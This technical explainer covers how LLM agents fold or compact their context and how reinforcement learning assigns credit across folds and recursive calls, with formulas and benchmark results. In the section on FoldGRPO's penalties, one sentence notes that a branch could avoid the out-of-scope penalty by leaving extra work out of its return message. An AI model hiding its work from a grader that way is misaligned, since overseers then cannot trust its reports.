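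In one run, the agent had to identify a research publication from a set of conditions. It explored the topic, found a candidate and searched for evidence, but couldn't confirm every condition. It then widened the search and found the right publication. Folding four branches reduced the full context from 107,000 tokens to 6,000. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they had already trained this agent, and we can't tell from a single successful run how often folding loses something important.

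### Choosing where to cut

The case for folding over compaction depends on the assumption that it matters whether the cut comes at the end of a subtask or at a length limit. The best evidence for this comes from a different method. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regularly asked a model whether to summarise its work so far. They gave it a short set of criteria for summarising if it had resolved a subtask and waiting if it was in the middle of a derivation. They compared this with summarising at fixed intervals, using roughly the same number of tokens. The method with criteria did better in 11 of 12 combinations of model and mathematics competition. For Qwen3-4B, the average score rose from 41.5 to 45.1.

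Li and colleagues also tracked how the fixed summaries changed that model's answers on one of the competitions. After a summary, 1,486 answers changed from wrong to right and 1,009 from right to wrong. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was correct would have raised the score from 41.4 to 52.9. An agent can't apply that rule in practice because it doesn't know which of its answers are correct, but the difference indicates how much badly timed summaries can lower the score.

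Models don't reliably choose good moments to summarise by themselves. Without the criteria, some of the models that Li and colleagues tested summarised at unhelpful times and others hardly ever did. Newer models differ just as much. Devoto and colleagues gave four of them a tool for replacing any part of their history with a summary, and told them to consider using it only when the context was 85% full. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% on 90 questions about US federal finances when it had the tool, compared with 21% under automatic compaction. Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool in only 4% of tasks, and at small budgets it did worse than with automatic compaction.

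The instructions explain at least some of this. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) told models to compact at task boundaries, and Opus did so three or four times in sessions of just over 100 turns. When Devoto and colleagues removed their 85% instruction, Opus also began to compact regularly, typically with only 16% of a 128,000-token budget in use. Compacting that early can lower scores. Without the instruction, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about eight points lower than with automatic compaction at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above.

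None of these experiments tested branches, which require an earlier decision. An agent that compacts its own history can choose what to remove after reading it, whereas a folding agent has to predict which work will form a self-contained subtask. If the prediction is wrong, the agent divides the work in the wrong place.

### What the agent can get back

The agent has no tool for reopening a closed branch, so it has to repeat the work in a new branch to recover a missing detail. In the BrowseComp-Plus set-up, it can reopen a page only with an identifier or address from an earlier search. If the return message left out both, the agent has to repeat the search too.

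The agent can't recover everything in a folded branch by repeating the work. Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Folio* that the same query may return different results later, and that repeating an action such as writing to a database may have side effects. The reasoning inside the branch is also gone, so a new branch might reach a different conclusion and the agent couldn't tell why.

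An RLM retains source text and stored results better because they stay in its variables. It doesn't keep the reasoning of a plain child call either, only the answer. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Language Models* that it also can't remove text the root has already read.

Later designs try to keep the active context short while preserving the full record. *ReFold* (2026) keeps the whole history and shortens only the version in the model's context, replacing finished turns with one-line notes. Folio labels every tool call, so the agent can look up the original result however many times the harness has folded the history. Suppose call 12 in the third turn returned a table of 900 rows. After folding, the agent's context contains a one-line entry labeled t3.12. The agent can use the label to fetch one row, or run a program that counts all 900 without loading the table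 into its context.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Folio solved 66 of 75 long tasks, while the same system with model-written summaries solved 54. Folio also changes how the agent takes notes and when the harness folds, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of recovery. Results from Devoto and colleagues better indicate how often agents need recovery. Their tool archives the original text, and GPT-6.1 Sol reopened archived text after 19% of its compactions, Kimi after 7% and DeepSeek after 3%. These are lower bounds on how often the models went back to the original text, and a model may also fail to notice that it needs to.

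Shao and colleagues tested several designs on four artificial tasks, such as remembering exact pieces of text and keeping a Sudoku board up to date. They used GPT-5.4 with a limit of 32,000 tokens and inputs up to 24 times that long. None of the existing methods, including context folding and the RLM, did all the tasks perfectly. In the Sudoku task, a model that can't edit text in place has to write out the whole board again after every move, and recovery doesn't fix this.

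### AgentFold: folding without branches

*AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as Sun and colleagues' paper, describes a variant without branches. At every step after the first, the agent writes an instruction for shortening its history along with its next tool call. The conference version has "Proactive Context Folding" in its title, so "context folding" now covers both designs.

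At step $t$, the model's input contains the question, the list of tools, summaries covering steps 1 to $t-2$, and the full record of step $t-1$. The model's folding instruction gives a range of steps, from $k$ to $t-1$, and a summary to replace them. If $k = t-1$, the new summary covers only the latest step, and the earlier summaries stay as they are. If $k$ is smaller, the new summary replaces the latest step and all the summaries back to step $k$.

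An agent might summarise step 5 as finding a candidate that needs checking. Four steps later, it could replace the summaries of steps 5 to 9 with a single sentence saying that the candidate doesn't fit. In one run, the agent recognised that steps 6 to 16 had made no progress, reduced them to one conclusion and tried a different line of search.

Unlike an agent that branches, AgentFold can decide which steps belong together after it has taken them. But it has to summarise each result almost immediately, so the raw text of a web page stays in context for only one more step, whereas a branch keeps it until the subtask is finished. If a detail seems unimportant when AgentFold summarises it, as the disk warning would, it is lost just as it would be in a compaction.

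AgentFold's advantage over repeated compaction is that it can leave a summary unchanged. Ye and colleagues illustrate this by assuming a 1% chance of losing a given detail each time an agent rewrites its whole history. The detail then survives 100 rewrites with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and 500 rewrites with probability 0.7%. AgentFold can still lose the detail when it first writes a summary, but a detail kept in a separate summary is safe until the agent merges that summary with others.

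Ye and colleagues found that even advanced models couldn't reliably produce this format from instructions alone. They generated example runs with open models, discarded steps with formatting errors and runs with too many tool failures, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to imitate the rest, without reinforcement learning. The resulting agent, AgentFold, scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, the open-web benchmark from which BrowseComp-Plus derives. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 49.7%. Those agents differ from AgentFold in both model and training, so the scores don't show how much folding contributed to AgentFold's result.

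The effect on context length is much clearer. AgentFold's context grew from about 3,500 tokens to 7,000 over 100 turns, 92% less than a plain agent would have accumulated. More than a fifth of the runs reached the 100-turn limit without finishing, even though most of the model's 128,000-token window was still free. When Ye and colleagues raised the limit, accuracy kept improving up to 256 turns, the highest limit they report scores for.

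## How does reinforcement learning assign credit across a fold?

A return message is an action of the model and the only record of the branch that later steps can use. Suppose the branch on the first part of the server log returns a message that omits the disk warning on machine 14. Nothing at that moment shows that the message is bad. If the attempt fails fifty steps later, the steps in between may all have been sensible given the context, and the mistake that training should discourage is the earlier omission.

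In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction summaries affect an agent's success. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of the tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. The best and worst results differ by only 13 tasks, but the agent needed just one summary per task on average, approximately.

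### FoldGRPO

Sun and colleagues trained their folding agent with a version of GRPO that they call FoldGRPO. It maximises

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\min\big(r_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

Here $i$ numbers the attempts in a group, $t$ numbers the tokens in an attempt, $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole group, and $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is the token's advantage. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares the token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it:

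$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta\big(\tau_{i,t} \mid q, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{i,<t})\big)}{\pi_{\text{old}}\big(\tau_{i,t} \mid q, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{i,<t})\big)}$$

Training raises the ratio above 1 when the advantage is positive and lowers it below 1 when the advantage is negative. The clip function removes the incentive for further change once the ratio reaches 1.28 or 0.8, which keeps each update small. Training sets the ratio to zero for text from a tool, so the model learns only from tokens it wrote.

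Both probabilities are conditioned on the folded history $\mathcal{F}(\tau_{i,<t})$. When the agent wrote a token in the main thread after the first branch, its context held the return message but not the log lines. If the training software scored that token against the full history, it would adjust the model for a situation that never arises in use. Training without any folds can cause a similar mismatch. After Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash without compaction, it scored 52.5% when tested without compaction and 48.2% with it. However, a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, did better with compaction after the same kind of training.

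The software splits each attempt into separate sequences, one for the main thread and one for each branch. Each branch's sequence ends with its return message, and the model is trained on the message's tokens there. In the main thread, the same words appear as tool output, which the model isn't trained on. During training, the only link between a return message and the steps that depend on it is therefore the reward, which all the sequences of an attempt share.

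Sun and colleagues set the baseline for judging an attempt by averaging the reward over attempts, not sequences. Suppose a successful attempt used one branch and a failed attempt used nine. Counting the main thread of each attempt, that makes two sequences with reward 1 and ten with reward 0. The mean over attempts is 0.5. Averaging over sequences would give 0.17 and make the baseline depend on how often the agents had branched.

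### The three penalties

With only the outcome reward, Sun and colleagues found that the agent learned two bad habits. It did token-heavy work in the main thread, which used up the window, and it often failed to return when a subtask was done, carrying on with the next piece of work in the same branch. They added a process reward $Q_{i,t}$ for each token to correct this:

$$\tilde{R}_{i,t} = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ R_i + Q_{i,t})\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{\tilde{R}_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

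The adjusted reward $\tilde{R}_{i,t}$ can't go below 0 or above 1, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's unadjusted rewards.

$Q_{i,t}$ is zero unless one of three penalties applies:

- When the main thread exceeds half the context limit, or 16,384 tokens, every token in it gets −1, apart from those in turns that open a branch.
- When a branch does work outside its assigned subtask, every token in the branch gets −0.2. GPT-5-nano judges this from the branch's prompt and return message.
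- When a tool call fails, every token in that turn gets −1.

If four of a group's eight attempts succeed, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. An unpenalised token in a successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. A token in an out-of-scope branch gets (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, and a token in an overlong main thread gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

In a failed attempt, the reward is already at its lower limit of 0, so penalties can't reduce it and every token gets −1 with or without them. The penalties therefore distinguish good from bad folding only within successful attempts. An agent that delegates well but gets the wrong answer receives the same signal on every token as one that fails without ever opening a branch.

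The penalties also have different effects on hard and easy tasks, as the same formula shows for groups with one, four and seven successes:

| Token | 1 of 8 succeed | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt, no penalty | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Successful attempt, out-of-scope branch | 2.04 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
| Successful attempt, overlong main thread or failed call | −0.38 | −1.00 | −2.65 |
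| Failed attempt, any token | −0.38 | −1.00 | −2.65 |

An out-of-scope branch in a successful attempt still gets a positive advantage if six or fewer of the eight attempts succeed. On harder tasks, training therefore makes such a branch more likely, though less so than a branch that kept to its subtask. This mild penalty is reasonable if the extra work sometimes helps to find the answer. The penalty for an overlong main thread is much harsher, since it makes a success count as a failure.

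None of the penalties depends on whether the return message contains what later steps need. GPT-5-nano compares the message with the assignment, so a message that omits the disk warning passes as long as it keeps to part 1 of the log. Because GPT-5-nano doesn't receive the branch's steps, a branch could also do extra work and avoid the penalty by not mentioning that work in the message. Only the outcome reward can teach the agent to preserve crucial information in its summaries, which Sun and colleagues say it learns to do.

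### Scores after training

Sun and colleagues trained each of their agents for 50 steps on 680 BrowseComp-Plus questions, separate from the 150 test questions, and 740 coding tasks from other collections. All the agents in the table use Seed-OSS-36B.

| Agent | Window | Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32K | GRPO | 0.446 | 0.480 |
| Plain | 327K | GRPO | 0.540 | 0.574 |
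| Summarising | 32K | GRPO | 0.527 | 0.550 |
| Folding | 32K | GRPO | 0.567 | 0.564 |
| Folding | 32K | FoldGRPO | 0.620 | 0.580 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary outcome reward. On BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO added 14.7 points to the untrained folding agent's score of 0.420, and the penalties added another 5.3. On SWE-bench Verified, GRPO added 7.2 points and the penalties 1.6. The penalties' gain equals eight more solved tasks on each benchmark, out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus and 500 on SWE-bench Verified. Chance could explain a difference that small between single training runs, but the penalties had a much clearer effect on how the agent used its branches.

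The paper's text gives the gain from the penalties on BrowseComp-Plus as 7.7%, but its table shows a gain of 5.3 points, a relative increase of about 9%. The scores on Sun and colleagues' project page match the table, so 5.3 points is the figure to use.

In the table, the folding agent trained with GRPO solved six more BrowseComp-Plus questions and seven more coding tasks than the summarising agent trained with the same reward. Before training, the gaps were five questions and two tasks, so the BrowseComp-Plus gap hardly changed until the penalties were added. The summarising agent had no process reward of its own, and one might have helped it too.

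The 2026 conference version, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, renames the method FoldPO. Its abstract still describes process rewards that encourage good task decomposition and context management.

### Branches in failed attempts

FoldGRPO discourages even the good branches in a failed attempt. *SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a subtask and the whole task have different outcomes. An untrained Qwen3-4B attempted 200 questions, and the result of each subtask was compared with a reference answer generated by Gemini-3.7-Flash. For 26.49% of subtasks, the subtask succeeded and the whole task failed, or the reverse.

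Their agent also branches and returns, but it divides the work more strictly. The planner can only open a branch or finish, and has no other tools. A branch starts with the original task and its own instructions, without the main thread. The two roles also get different credit:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{plan}} = A^{\text{group}} + B \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_{\text{branch}} = \max(A^{\text{group}},\,0) + \delta$$

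$A^{\text{group}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage. In the group with four successes, it gives a planning token in a failed attempt −1 but a branch token 0, because this term can reward a branch for a success but doesn't penalize it for a failure. The branch's other signal, $\delta$, comes from a stronger teacher model, which scores each token the branch wrote. The score is positive if the teacher is more likely than the branch to write that token in the same context, and negative if it is less likely.

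The term $B$ compares planning decisions across attempts that had the same history up to that point. Suppose five attempts begin by reading part 1 of the log and get equivalent reports. Three of them then check the disk on machine 14, and two of those succeed. The other two read part 3 instead, and both fail. The success rate from that point is 67% for checking the disk and zero for reading part 3, so the planner's tokens for checking the disk get more credit. This needs no extra attempts, but matching histories are scarce, and only 23.51% of planning decisions fell at a point where different attempts had made different choices.

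Wu and colleagues averaged scores over eleven sets of text questions. The full method, which rewards branches for successes but doesn't penalize them for failures, scored 46.10%. A version that also penalized branches for failures scored 44.99%. This 1.1-point difference is about as large as the variation between the method's own training runs, so the evidence for leaving out the penalty is still weak. The teacher's feedback helped more, adding 3.9 points to the same architecture trained with GRPO. Comparing planning decisions then added another 1.2 points, and simply scaling up the planner's existing credit didn't achieve the same effect.

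However, this scheme helps little with the disk warning. The return message counts as part of the branch, so it isn't penalized when leaving out the warning causes the failure. The teacher can't supply the missing signal because it scores the message in the branch's own context, where nothing yet connects machine 14 with the failure.

*Self-Credit* (2026) uses the agent's own summaries from successful and failed attempts in the same group to assign credit more finely, giving some parts of an attempt more weight than others.

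### FoldAct

Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that earlier methods are wrong to treat a summary like any other action. Their agent has no branches. It writes summaries as it works, with one part for its reasoning and another for the facts it has found, and its context then consists of the question and the latest summary. But the summary still has the same double role as a return message, and they name three difficulties this causes.

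A standard method adds up the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, over all the tokens the model wrote. Summaries are short, so they supply little of the gradient, however important they are. For example, if summary tokens make up 10% of the total, they supply only about 10% of the gradient.

The model learns from contexts that it wrote itself. A poor summary leads to poor later steps, training on those steps can make the next summaries worse, and training may collapse. Any search agent that changes its queries also changes what it reads next, so Shao and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that learning from self-written contexts violates a standard reinforcement learning assumption, that what the model observes doesn't depend on its policy. But a bad summary, unlike a bad query, can remove everything that came before it.

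The last difficulty is the amount of computation. Each summary changes the context, so the software has to run the model separately on every version of the context instead of processing an attempt as one continuous text.

FoldAct addresses the first two with a loss, the quantity that training minimises, in three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{summary}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

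Summaries and actions have separate losses, each with its own advantages, so the number of tokens in the summaries no longer determines how much they influence training. A summary gets +0.2 if the agent used it and the task succeeded, and −0.2 if the agent wrote it before there was any information to summarise. The bonus still depends on the final outcome and is the same for every summary used in a successful attempt, even one that omitted something the agent recovered by luck.

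The consistency loss comes closer to testing what a summary left out. The software stores the full history $h_{0:t}$ and compares the model's predictions with those it makes from the shortened context $s_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{0:t})\big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The loss is high if the model would check machine 14 after reading the full log but not after reading the summary. But the loss acts on the probabilities of tokens the model has already written. It encourages the same behaviour in both contexts and doesn't directly penalize the earlier summary.

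To speed up training, Shao and colleagues train on a random half of the turns in each attempt. A training step took about 934 seconds, compared with 4,847 for training on the complete history at every turn, which also ran out of memory. Their abstract reports this as a 5.19-fold speedup. A step took only 98 seconds without the consistency loss, which stabilises training, so that loss accounts for most of the remaining time.

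The evidence that the consistency loss stabilizes training comes from two runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the loss, the model began to produce large amounts of repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. The run that used the loss stayed stable.

The effect on accuracy is less consistent. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several documents, the consistency loss raised the share of exactly correct answers from 26.7% to 29.5%. The best competing agent reached only 22.7%, but it scored higher on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers (41.5 against 38.5). On PopQA, which has simpler factual questions, the consistency loss made no real difference. Shao and colleagues don't test the separate losses by themselves, so their results don't show whether the small share of gradient was actually limiting the summaries.

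### Training summaries on the task reward alone

CompactionRL provides a more direct test. Li and colleagues gave summary tokens a share of the reward for the whole task instead of a separate reward, reasoning that a hand-designed measure may not reflect which details turn out to be useful. For comparison, they also trained agents that worked with summaries but were not trained on the summary tokens. The scores are percentages on the 200 SWE-bench tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. All versions used compaction during testing.

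| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Trained, summary tokens skipped | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| Trained, summary tokens included | 56.0 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Trained, summary tokens skipped | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Trained, summary tokens included | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain appeared even when the agent was not trained on its summaries, perhaps because it learned to work from the summaries it had. On Terminal-Bench, almost all of the gain required training on the summaries. The averages cover three evaluations of each trained model, not three training runs, but both models show the same pattern. The results suggest that a model can learn to summarize from an outcome reward even when summary tokens contribute only a small share of the gradient.

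Giving summaries more weight may hurt performance. Li and colleagues tried averaging the loss over segments, counting each stretch of work and each summary as one segment, so that a token in a short summary has far more influence than a token in a long stretch of work. GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4 to 60.0, almost back to where it started. This is a reason to doubt that a larger share of the gradient is enough by itself, but it doesn't refute FoldAct, because averaging over segments also gives extra weight to attempts with many compactions, and FoldAct uses separate rewards as well as separate losses.

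CompactionRL also replaces the comparison within a group with a critic, a second model that estimates the expected reward from the current context. Training then doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt in a group, and each token gets its own advantage. SUPO, described in *Beyond the Context Window* by Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), gives every segment of an attempt the same group-based advantage, as GRPO does. Several members of that team also worked on context folding. When Li and colleagues compared the two methods, SUPO scored 61.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3 on Terminal-Bench, below CompactionRL on both. Z.AI has since used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

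With a critic, the training software also has to decide how far credit should reach back. If it treats each segment separately, the final reward appears at the end of every one, as if the first summary had come just before the result. CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying the advantages in segment $s$ by

$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote after that segment, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are settings that control how quickly credit fades. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9999, a summary followed by 10,000 tokens keeps about 37% of its advantage, and one followed by 30,000 keeps about 5%. Without the correction, GLM-4.5-Air scored 63.0 on SWE-bench Verified. The correction assumes that earlier actions matter less to the result, which is often reasonable but fails for the disk warning, where the early omission is the cause of the failure.

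A critic could in principle measure how much a fold reduces the chance of success. If it estimated a 60% chance just before a summary and 30% just after, the difference would be a direct estimate of the summary's effect. This would require passing the critic's estimates across the boundary between segments. Li and colleagues chose the simpler correction because the exact calculation would prevent the software from processing segments in parallel.

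## How are models trained to call copies of themselves?

A context-folding agent produces one history with parts cut out, while a recursive model produces a tree of separate calls, each with its own context. If the root starts 50 children on the server log, one attempt consists of 51 texts, all written by the same model. Training can use all or only some of these texts. Using the children's texts requires a way to judge how well each child did its subtask, which the root has only just created. The simplest option is to leave the children's texts out of training.

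### Training only the root

Zhang and colleagues trained RLM-Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to act as a recursive language model (RLM). They reasoned that a child at recursion depth 1 handles an ordinary language model request, a short text with a question. The root's task is less familiar because it has to use code to explore a variable and decide when a call is worthwhile.

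The training examples came from a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which acted as the root on 750 tasks from LongBench Pro, a collection of long-document tasks unrelated to the test benchmarks. Qwen3-8B answered its subcalls. This produced 2,250 trajectories. Zhang and colleagues dropped those that scored zero or ended after a single turn, which left 1,072. They made each turn of the root a separate example, with the history so far as the input and the root's next output as the text to imitate.

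The larger model often confused writing out a final answer with naming the variable that holds it. It got the written form wrong in 16% of turns and the variable form in 13%. A script repaired these mistakes before training, which made the trained model much better. Selecting runs by their score wouldn't have removed them, because the model can make a mistake during a run and still recover.

Fine-tuning took 48 GPU-hours. Across the four benchmarks from the main tests, the trained model had a median relative improvement of 28% over untrained Qwen3-8B, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. That is a large gain for so little training, but the starting point was low. Zhang and colleagues had found that untrained Qwen3-8B wasn't good enough at coding to work well as an RLM.

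Imitation trains the root to copy every turn of a run that scored above zero, including wasted calls. It doesn't show the root whether dividing the task differently would have worked better. To learn that, a model has to try its own divisions and receive a reward for them.

### Training the root with frozen workers

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduces a system in which a root model, called the orchestrator, splits a task and runs subagents on the parts in parallel. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the system can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

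Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of an earlier version of the model, and the training software treats what they return like the output of a tool. This avoids both having to divide the credit for a correct answer among subagents that may not all have done well and the instability of training many agents at once on a sparse reward.

The drawback of freezing the workers is that they can't adapt. If a worker tends to leave warnings like the one on machine 14 out of its reports, the orchestrator can learn to write clearer instructions or to check the log again, but the worker will keep writing the same kind of report.

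The orchestrator may also learn not to delegate. Kimi's training includes extra rewards for orchestration that shrink as training continues. As they shrink, an orchestrator can go back to working without subagents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this serial collapse. It also found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

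### One reward for the whole tree

In *The Era of Agentic Organization*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained one model to act as both an organizer and its workers, a method they call AsyncThink. When the organizer writes a fork tag with a question, a worker starts on the question while the organizer keeps thinking. The organizer writes a join tag to get the worker's result, and waits if the worker hasn't finished. Workers can't start workers of their own.

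Before reinforcement learning, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept using the same two arrangements of forks and joins, so they put randomly chosen arrangements into its prompt to give the model more patterns to explore. After this stage, the model could write the tags but solved none of the test puzzles. The reward in the next stage was

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\,\frac{\min(\eta/c,\ \tau)}{\tau}$$

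Here $\eta$ is the average number of workers active at a time, $c$ is the maximum number of agents including the organizer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The threshold $\tau$ caps the bonus because keeping workers busy is easier than finding the right answer. If $c$ is 4 and $\tau$ is 0.5, an average of one active worker gives half the maximum bonus, two gives all of it, and more than two adds nothing. An attempt with badly formed tags gets a fixed score for the error instead.

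Chi and colleagues used GRPO and gave every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether the organizer or a worker wrote it. A worker that answers its question correctly therefore gets a negative signal if the organizer makes a mistake later.

Even this coarse signal was enough to train Qwen3-4B on a puzzle that asks for four different ways to combine given numbers into a target. AsyncThink found all four in 89.0% of cases, compared with 68.6% for a model trained to reason in a single sequence. Some of the lead may come from a larger token budget, because the organizer's 2,000-token limit resets after every join. On AIME-24, a mathematics competition, AsyncThink scored 38.7%, the same as a majority vote over four separate attempts, but it was faster because the longest chain of tokens that had to be generated in sequence was 28% shorter.

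Without the fine-tuning on examples, the score on the number puzzle fell to 64.8%, below that of the ordinary model. The model still learned to fork, but it kept only one agent working at a time. Removing the bonus for parallel work lowered the score less, to 85.3%, and made the longest chain 38% longer. Chi and colleagues also tried a bonus for forking again after a join, but it made training unstable and sometimes led to nearly sequential work.

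### Recursive Agent Optimization

Apurva Gandhi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon published *Recursive Agent Optimization* in May 2026 and revised it in October. Their method, RAO, gives every call its own reward and trains calls at more than one level of recursion.

The harness resembles that of an RLM with several levels of recursion, and every agent is a copy of the same model. Unlike the original RLM, the harness can run several children at once, and a child can return any Python object, such as a table. Each attempt produces an execution tree, where each node is an agent working on one task.

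The reward for a node with task $X$ and trajectory $\tau_X$ is

$$R(X, \tau_X) = s(X, \tau_X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c, \tau_c)$$

The first term is the node's own success, between 0 and 1. $C(X)$ is the set of children it started directly, and the second term is their success rate multiplied by a bonus weight $\lambda$, or zero if there are no children. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a successful parent with two successful children out of three receives 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. If the parent fails, it still receives about 0.27 for the same children.

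A successful parent with no children receives a reward of 1, while one that delegates a single trivial subtask can receive 1.4. The bonus therefore rewards delegation itself as well as its quality. Gandhi and colleagues used it on only one of their three main benchmarks, to get delegation started, and set $\lambda$ to zero on the others because the untrained model already delegated enough.

Rewarding the root and child separately can distinguish a bad instruction from bad work. Suppose the root calls a child to list the errors in a slice of the log. If the child lists them correctly, it gets its reward even if the root then fails because the list doesn't include the disk warning. If the instruction was to list all warnings and the child left one out, the child loses its reward, provided the checker detects the omission. But the root's reward covers its whole trajectory, so it doesn't identify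 the bad instruction as the cause of the failure. With the bonus switched on, the root also gets credit when a child correctly completes a task that wasn't the one needed.

To turn rewards into advantages, Gandhi and colleagues run $G$ attempts at the same root task, eight in their experiments. They compare each node with the average root reward of the other attempts:

$$A(\tau^{(g)}) = R(\tau^{(g)}) - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} R_{\text{root}}^{(g')}$$

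This is a leave-one-out baseline, because it leaves out the attempt that it judges. Suppose four of the eight roots succeed and there is no bonus. For a tree with a successful root, three of the other seven roots succeeded, so the baseline is 3/7. For a tree with a failed root, it is 4/7. The children's advantages are then:

| | Child succeeds | Child fails |
|---|---|---|
| Root succeeds | 0.57 | −0.43 |
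| Root fails | 0.43 | −0.57 |

A good child in a failed attempt still gets a positive signal, which FoldGRPO can't give to a good branch.

The baseline doesn't bias training on average. It depends only on the other attempts, so it is independent of the trajectory $\tau$ that it judges. The term it adds to the expected gradient is therefore a product,

$$\mathbb{E}[b]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)] = 0$$

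where $b$ is the baseline. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible trajectories always sum to one, so increases for some must balance decreases for others.

The baseline reflects the difficulty of the root task, not the child's subtask. If only one root in eight succeeds, a successful child in a failed tree gets 0.86, however easy its subtask was. If seven roots succeed, a successful child in the one failed tree gets 0. Comparing children on the same subtask would be more precise, but each attempt divides the task differently, so a child usually has no match in the other attempts. Gandhi and colleagues accept a noisier signal to avoid running extra attempts or training a critic.

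Children can also outnumber roots so heavily that they dominate the training. To prevent this, RAO gives each trajectory at depth $d$ the weight

$$w_d = \frac{N}{(D+1)\,N_d}$$

where $N$ is the total number of trajectories in the batch, $N_d$ is the number at that depth, and $D$ is the greatest depth, counting the root as zero. With 4 root trajectories and 40 child trajectories, each root gets 44/(2 × 4) = 5.5 and each child gets 44/(2 × 40) = 0.55. Both levels then have a total weight of 22.

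Since the model uses the same weights at every level of recursion, practice on subtasks also trains it for larger tasks. Subtasks are often easier than the task they come from, so the model has some successes to learn from even while it still fails at the original task. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as a curriculum the model generates for itself.

### What RAO gained

Gandhi and colleagues built TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game, as their most controlled test. The agent has to make an item from a recipe whose ingredients may need recipes of their own, and the game can check exactly whether each agent made the item it was asked for. They trained Qwen3-4B only on medium tasks, which had four to six levels of recipes, while hard tasks had seven to nine. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after training with and without recursion.

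| Tasks | Single agent, 8K window | Recursive, 8K | Single agent, 256K | Recursive, 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 95 | 73 | 96 |
| Easy | 55 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Medium | 17 | 96 | 87 | 98 |
| Hard | 0 | 88 | 20 | 88 |

With the small window, the single agent may fail simply because it runs out of space. The models in the last two columns were trained with a 40,000-token window and tested with a 256,000-token one, which was enough for every task. Yet on hard tasks the recursive agent scored 88% and the single agent 20%. Even with 25 attempts at each hard task, where one success was enough, the single agent solved only 48%.

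On the hard tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent was 2.5 times as fast because it could craft independent ingredients in parallel. It processed 1.2 million tokens per task, compared with 8.6 million for the single agent, which carried its whole history from step to step. But nearly all of the single agent's tokens could come from the KV cache, and the recursive agent wrote almost three times as much new text, so which agent is cheaper depends on how much the provider charges for cached tokens.

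OOLONG-Real tests whether an agent can gather information from long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The recursive agent averaged 0.320 and the single agent 0.203. Both used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a 32,000-token window, but even the shortest transcripts were 55,000 tokens long. The single agent therefore learned to search for keywords, while the recursive agent learned to have copies of itself read the text in pieces. The window was 256,000 tokens in testing, enough to hold the transcripts, but by then the single agent had learned not to read them. The comparison therefore favours recursion, and is little evidence of how well a single agent would do if trained with enough space. The recursive agent also took 14 times as long as the single agent, because it read everything.

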